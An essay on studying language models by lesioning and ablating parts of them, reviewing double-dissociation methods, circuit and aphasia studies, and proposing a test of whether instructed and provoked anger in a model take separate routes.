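Researchers have begun to damage neural networks much as strokes damage brains and check which abilities fail together. Nobody appears to have done this to compare ordered and provoked anger. But studies of grammar, meaning and simple decisions show that double dissociations occur in networks and that they can be misread in some ways.

### Separate neurons and separate subspaces

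Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three ways in which a network might keep two tasks apart:

- **Unit modularity.** Each task has its own neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity.** The tasks may share neurons, but they use subspaces at right angles to each other.
- **Linear modularity.** The tasks use different subspaces, which need not be at right angles.

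Suppose an activation consists of the values of two neurons, and an order and an insult each shift it in their own direction. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each cause has its own neuron. If they are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both causes, but rotating the axes gives each cause its own axis. If they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), no rotation can do this, but a researcher can still calculate how much each cause contributed.

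In the last case, let the order contribute 2 and the insult 5. The activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Ordinary directional ablation of the order's direction leaves (0, 4), because it also removes the 3 that the insult contributed along that direction. Setting only the order's contribution to zero leaves (3, 4), which is what the insult would have produced alone. Ordinary directional ablation could therefore make two separable causes look as if they shared a route.

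Researchers don't know such directions in advance, so Saha and colleagues trained a matrix *Q* to find them. Multiplying an activation by *Q* gives a new list of numbers in three blocks, one for each of the two tasks and a residual for everything else. Training favours a *Q* for which each task's block contains enough information to do that task. They then set one block to zero, converted the result back with the inverse of *Q*, ran the rest of the network, and measured its accuracy on both tasks.

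They summarise the outcome in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the drops in accuracy on the first and second tasks when researchers remove that task's own block. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the drops when they remove the other task's block. For example, if removing the first block lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on the first task and 5 on the second, and removing the second block lowers it by 10 points on the first task and 40 on the second, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The index would approach 1 for a perfect double dissociation.

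The researchers first tested recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and are far simpler than language models. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 laboratory tasks. The table compares two unrelated tasks: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Softplus and tanh are the functions the units apply to their inputs.

| How the researchers divided the network | Softplus network | Tanh network |
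|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Into linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A researcher who removed only neurons from the tanh network would have concluded that the two tasks were inseparable. A longer search for the best way to assign neurons raised the index only to 0.08. A researcher could make the same mistake about anger if an order and an insult used different subspaces of the same neurons.

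Other recurrent networks judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. Single directions tracked motion and colour well, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace for motion reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%, and removing the subspace for colour had the reverse effect. Similarly, an emotion vector could track anger closely even if the model doesn't depend on it to write an angry reply.

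The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models. They tested the subspaces by finding a sentence's nearest neighbours in each. Neighbours in the grammar subspace mostly had the same structure but different words, while those in the meaning subspace were mostly paraphrases.

This is a test of retrieval. The researchers did not remove the grammar subspace and check whether the model started to write ungrammatical sentences that still made sense. Their abstract describes the result as a dissociation under ablation, but in language models they showed only that the two kinds of information are separable. They name behavioural tests as a natural next step.

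### Circuits and lesions in language models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle did intervene in language models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They looked for a division like the one some neuroscientists argue exists in the human brain, between a network for language and the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. They gave five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters five "formal" tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five "functional" tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

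For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They tested each circuit by replacing the signals on all connections outside it with signals from a different prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap |
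|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 |

Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as the hypothesis of separate networks predicts. But formal circuits overlapped with one another only slightly more, so there was no sign of a single language network. Every circuit included all the MLPs. Leaving out the connections common to all the tasks shrank each circuit by half or more, but lowered the median overlap between tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10.

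A second measure gave a different result. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, scoring it 1 if it did as well as the whole model and 0 if it did no better than a model given the wrong prompt. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. When they ran circuits from one group on tasks from the other, the median was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. These scores are all low, but grouping the tasks by score put all the formal tasks together. They think this measure is valid because a circuit scores higher if it contains the most important connections.

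A further reason to prefer it comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), in which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues had five Pythia models repeat a token that had appeared earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found for one frequency group generally worked for the others. In every model but the smallest, a core set of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

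The researchers call this phantom specialisation. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token produced different circuits. To check that their method could detect a real division, they trained small transformers to follow one of two quite different rules, depending on a cue. The circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure. So if a circuit for ordered anger and one for provoked anger shared few connections, researchers would still have to test whether each could produce the other kind of anger.

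Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five language models of about a billion parameters each and tested them for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of a model to zero at a time, then used another model to check 112,426 of the models' outputs for symptoms such as missing function words.

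Damage to attention and damage to MLPs caused at least one symptom about equally often, in 57% and 59% of outputs, but the mix of symptoms differed. Damaged MLPs led to vague, formulaic or irrelevant text, while damaged attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word form. The average difference between the two symptom profiles was small, and neither kind of damage removed one ability while sparing another.

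The symptoms also combined differently than they do in patients. In a sample labelled by specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did. Roll and colleagues infer that the human syndromes depend on how the brain is organised, rather than arising whenever a system that uses language is damaged.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, came closer to a double dissociation. They used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to 8 of 64 small networks, called experts. The researchers ranked the experts by how much worse the model did without each one, then replaced the weights of the top tenth for a given task with random ones. Damaging the experts for meaning reduced a score for judging sentence similarity from 0.57 to 0.11. Damaging the experts for grammar reduced accuracy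 on grammatical judgements from 75% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

But they discuss scores only for the ability each lesion targeted, and a double dissociation also requires the other ability to survive. They also spared four experts that ranked among the top 15 for both tasks. This makes the lesions more selective but hides how much the tasks share, much as researchers can make a patient's deficit look pure by ignoring other impairments. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) adds that the router may be part of the reason such damage appears local.

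### A stroke and a search

A stroke occurs where a blood vessel fails, regardless of what symptoms result. Saha and colleagues, by contrast, trained *Q* to separate two tasks and kept the version that did best on a rough measure of dissociation. A sufficiently flexible search might find such a split in any network.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a search can badly mislead. The researchers looked for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model sound like a person with aphasia when it told a story or explained how to make a sandwich. The types of aphasia they targeted included Broca's (halting speech with broken grammar) and Wernicke's (fluent speech that makes little sense). A classifier trained on transcripts of patients guided the search, which reached its target in 38 of 42 attempts.

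The symptoms rarely carried over to other prompts, even though the result looks like a collection of clinical cases. When the models with Broca-like and Wernicke-like damage answered new prompts, only 1 of 184 scored answers was of the intended type. The damage made their language worse in general, but the specific pattern appeared almost only in the answer that had guided the search. The two kinds of lesion also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one.

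Saha and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran several controls on their recurrent networks:

- They tried to separate tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052.
- For the motion and colour tasks, they replaced each trained map with random ones that stretched the activations by the same amounts. The average index fell from 0.261 to 0.0009.
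- They trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers, which gave an average of 0.010.

The researchers also measured the index on trials held out from training. Together, these controls make it very unlikely that the dissociations are artifacts of the search, at least in recurrent networks. A language model has thousands of dimensions instead of 256, which allows more accidental solutions, so anyone studying one would need to repeat the controls.

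The controls cannot show that the search found the only possible division. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every candidate explanation of some small networks and finds that several subspaces can match the same computation perfectly. A search might also find a subspace that affects the output through a dormant path. A dissociation from a well-controlled search is therefore stronger evidence that two causes are separable than that a particular subspace is the route of one of them.

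Using a program to search for lesions in a model gives better evidence than studying stroke patients in one respect. A researcher can record every lesion the program tried and report how many produced each pattern, while published patient cases seldom include this information.

### A nerve tract and a direction

A stroke can interrupt the voluntary fibres to the face and spare other fibres because they run in different places, but a direction in the residual stream has no such location. Saha and colleagues point out that neurologists can infer separate functions from local damage because neighbouring neurons tend to serve the same function, whereas the neurons of an artificial network have no spatial arrangement. The finding that the two facial disorders come from the front and back of the brainstem therefore has no direct counterpart for two subspaces.

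Cutting a nerve tract also has a lasting effect, at least for a while, but a model can restore a direction that researchers have removed. A later layer can write to it again, or an attention head can retrieve the instruction from the system prompt again. Researchers can prevent this by removing the direction at every later layer and token, but then they learn less about where the model uses it.

It also matters when the damage acts. In the aphasia search, the researchers left the heads working while the model read the prompt and disabled them only while it wrote the answer. This eliminated the effects of 53 of the 54 lesions they had found by then, so the heads had mainly affected how the model processed the prompt. Similarly, a lesion that abolished anger on instruction might stop the model from understanding the word "furiously" in the prompt without harming anything it uses to write a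 furious reply.

Redundancy creates another difference. When Roll and colleagues lesioned a 7-billion-parameter model, removing parts of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and clear symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers at once. So if damage to a larger model leaves provoked anger intact, the damage may have been too small to affect anything.

These points call for caution, but the method is still worth using. Someone with access to a model's weights can calculate exactly which heads and neurons write to a subspace and which read from it, whereas neurologists have to combine evidence from strokes in people with fibre tracing in monkeys. After removing an instruction subspace, a researcher could therefore restore it and remove the heads that write to it instead. If each removal eliminated ordered anger but not provoked anger, the case for separate routes would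 be much stronger than if the researcher had removed only the subspace.

### Emotion that researchers know from text

A doctor can tell whether a joke amused someone by watching the healthy half of the face, listening for a laugh and asking the patient. With a language model, researchers mostly use text to produce the emotion, find its representation and measure its effect.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Adam Hollowell tried to repeat the work on Claude's emotion vectors with Gemma 2 27B, which had only been through pretraining. The vectors, extracted using 205,200 stories written by Claude, had much the same arrangement as Claude's. But Hollowell concludes that this describes how the model represents emotion in Claude's writing, which may not be how it represents emotion in other text.

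*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty by extracting vectors from two sets of stories, each written by a different model. This can separate the effects of the stories from the effects of the model reading them, but both sets are still stories.

A test for dissociation can mislead if the subspace labelled "emotion" contains hostile vocabulary instead. Removing it would make both ordered and provoked replies sound calmer. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that orders and emotions share a processing stage for anger, when the two kinds of reply shared only some words.

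A researcher could partly check this by measuring the model's decisions, such as whether the insulted shop chatbot still grants a refund that the customer is due, or which of two tasks it chooses next. A subspace that affected these decisions as well as the wording would be a better candidate for an emotion representation. But a model told to sound furious might also refuse the refund as part of the act, and a calculation about how to treat rude customers could change the decision without any emotion representation.

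### Two patients and two copies

Adult human brains have the same facial tracts in roughly the same places, so neurologists can compare strokes in two people. But even two models of the same design can use different neurons for the same job if their training started from different random weights. Saha and colleagues had to train a separate map for each of the ten networks that judged motion and colour, although the size of the dissociation varied little from one network to another.

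Representations of emotion are easier to match between models than neurons are. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared three sizes of Gemma 2, each before and after instruction training. For each of the 15 pairs, he used some emotions to fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, then used the map to predict the second model's vectors for other emotions. The predicted vector was almost always closest to the actual vector for the right emotion.

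The models differed more in the depth at which an emotion's vector raised the score of that emotion's own name. In the two smaller sizes, it typically did so from the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it did so only at layer 23, about halfway through. An ablation at a quarter of the model's depth might therefore affect different stages of processing in the small and large models. These models also belong to one family. Similar emotion vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour, either. In Jeong's comparison, the Llama model that held to its answers under pressure was also more compliant about procedures, while the Qwen model showed the opposite pattern.

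Roll and colleagues found some reassuring evidence about lesions. Damage produced a very similar mix of symptoms in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, with average cosine similarities of about 0.94. Instruction-trained models had 81% fewer symptoms than base models, but in similar proportions.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by damaging two copies of one model. The comparison assumes that the two systems were alike before the damage, and identical copies meet that assumption better than any two patients could. Researchers can test the copies before the damage, which neurologists can rarely do with patients. However, the result applies to only that model until someone repeats it in others.

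### A worked test

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers find an open model that answers insults angrily as reliably as it follows an order to sound furious. (Few assistants would qualify, so they might have to fine-tune one, or study Gemma's frustration over rejected puzzles instead.) They measure three things:

- **Ordered anger:** how often the model replies angrily to a polite question when told to answer furiously.
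- **Provoked anger:** how often it replies angrily to an insult, with no order about tone.
- **Formatting:** how often it obeys an order to reply in exactly three bullet points.

The researchers choose prompts on which the intact model scores 80% on each task. The double dissociation index subtracts the drop on one task from the drop on another, so a difference in difficulty between the tasks could distort it.

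They then use half of the prompts to find two subspaces and keep the other half for testing. The instruction subspace captures what an order to sound furious changes, in the layers just after the model has read the order. The emotion subspace captures the difference between provoked anger and calm, in later layers, shortly before the model selects its words. The three hypotheses predict the following scores, in per cent:

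| Hypothesis | Subspace removed | Ordered anger | Provoked anger | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared route | Instruction | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| One shared route | Emotion | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Two separate routes | Instruction | 20 | 75 | 20 or 80 |
| Two separate routes | Emotion | 75 | 20 | 80 |
| Separate early stages, shared late stage | Instruction | 20 | 75 | 20 or 80 |
| Separate early stages, shared late stage | Emotion | 20 | 20 | 80 |

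If instructions and emotions share one route, an order to be furious changes the same representation that an insult does, so removing either subspace weakens both the ordered and the provoked anger. As with the removals discussed earlier, only the late removal, here of the emotion subspace, can show whether separate early routes join.

With two separate routes, the index is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. With a shared late stage, removing the emotion subspace lowers ordered anger by 60 points, so the index is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The index is also 0 with a single shared route, so researchers couldn't distinguish these two hypotheses by the index alone, even though a shared late stage would still let them switch off ordered anger without affecting provoked anger.

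The formatting task is needed mainly to interpret the last row. If both kinds of anger disappear and the model still writes three bullet points, the removal probably damaged something specific to anger or to emotional style. If formatting also falls to 20%, the model may have become incoherent, and the result is consistent with all three hypotheses. Adding an order to reply cheerfully would help, because a model might still write bullet points after losing the ability to express any emotion.

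The rate at which the model follows formatting instructions also shows how it is failing to follow instructions. If removing the instruction subspace leaves that rate at 80%, the model has lost something particular to the order to sound furious. If the rate falls to 20% while provoked anger stays at 75%, the model has lost a more general ability to follow orders, which would be closer to volitional facial paresis.

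The choice of layer could mislead the researchers in two ways. If they took the emotion subspace from too early a layer, it might represent the customer's hostility rather than the anger of the reply. Removing it would then leave intact the anger the model was instructed to express, even if the routes joined later, and the results would suggest two separate routes. If they took the instruction subspace from too late a layer, it might include a shared representation of anger, and the results would suggest one shared route. The researchers should repeat both removals at several depths.

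Real results would probably show only a partial dissociation. Removing the emotion subspace might reduce provoked anger to 20% of its original level and ordered anger to 50%. The order might have a second path to the output, or both causes might depend on the same stage, with the order driving it more strongly. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by removing more of the subspace in steps. If ordered anger also nearly disappeared, a shared stage would be more likely, although some other part of the model could still compensate.

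Each removal also needs a comparison with random damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares targeted damage with the random removal of the same kind of parameters. The aphasia study shows that, without such a control, a nonspecific effect can look like a precise repair. Removing a lesion's own direction from the residual stream made the intended type of aphasia disappear in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51, and most of the resulting text was garbled.

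The damage should also be equally severe in the two copies. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares damage to comprehension and production, measures severity by how much a lesion changes the model's probabilities for the next token. In the anger test, the researchers could match the two removals this way on ordinary text with no order or insult. The same paper withdraws two measures of dissociation, one because it depended on the scale of the scores and the other because it reflected a term that both scores shared. The scores for ordered and provoked anger could share such a term if the same model judged both and tended, for example, to count short replies as angry.

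Researchers should count angry replies, because the ablations in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* measured only a loss along the emotion direction inside the model. They should also replace the activations in a subspace with values from calm prompts instead of setting them to zero.

### Which conclusions would carry over

Selective control is the easiest conclusion to carry over to models. If removing a subspace stopped a model from being angry on order but left provoked anger and formatting intact, developers could control one kind of anger without the other, whatever theory explained it. They would still have to show that this worked on new prompts. In the aphasia study, the classifier assigned the intended type to 67 of 153 answers to new prompts when the models were steered, but to only 1 of 139 when heads were removed from the same models.

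A double dissociation in a model would also support neurologists' main conclusion, that each kind of output depends on something the other does not need, or needs less. In some respects the evidence would be better than evidence from two patients, because copies of a model start out identical and researchers can report every lesion. If the researchers measured the replies and ran the controls, the conclusion would be about causes, not just about what information is present.

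A dissociation in a model would not show that it has separate modules for following instructions and for emotion. Plaut's reading network showed that crossed deficits can arise without a separate module for each ability. In a language model, two separable subspaces can also both involve every neuron in a layer, with no boundary between them. Saha and colleagues found that the residual block could also contain task-relevant information, apparently shared or redundant. "Route" is a reasonable name for what the experiment would identify, as long as it isn't taken to mean a physically separate pathway.

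The result also wouldn't tell us much about the human face. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) reason from models to people differently, starting from something a model lacks. They added noise to LLaVA, a model that names pictures but has no stage for assembling speech sounds. They predicted that it would have trouble with the same pictures as patients when the patients' errors came from choosing a word by its meaning, but not when they came from assembling its sounds.

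The researchers compared the model with 88 patients on 175 pictures. For six of eight types of response, the pictures that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for the patients too (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). For the other two, which the researchers had expected not to match, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, no better than chance. The correlations are modest, and the prediction was firm for only six of the eight types. But the argument depends on a known difference between the model and the brain, whereas a double dissociation for anger would show only that training can separate two causes in a system with no face.

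Such a test could establish even less about felt emotion. A patient with emotional facial paresis may be thoroughly amused while one side of the mouth stays slack. The dissociation is in the smile, and we know about the amusement from the rest of the face and from what the patient says. If removing a subspace stopped a chatbot from answering insults angrily, the scores would look the same whether the subspace had carried something like anger or only information about how angry people write.
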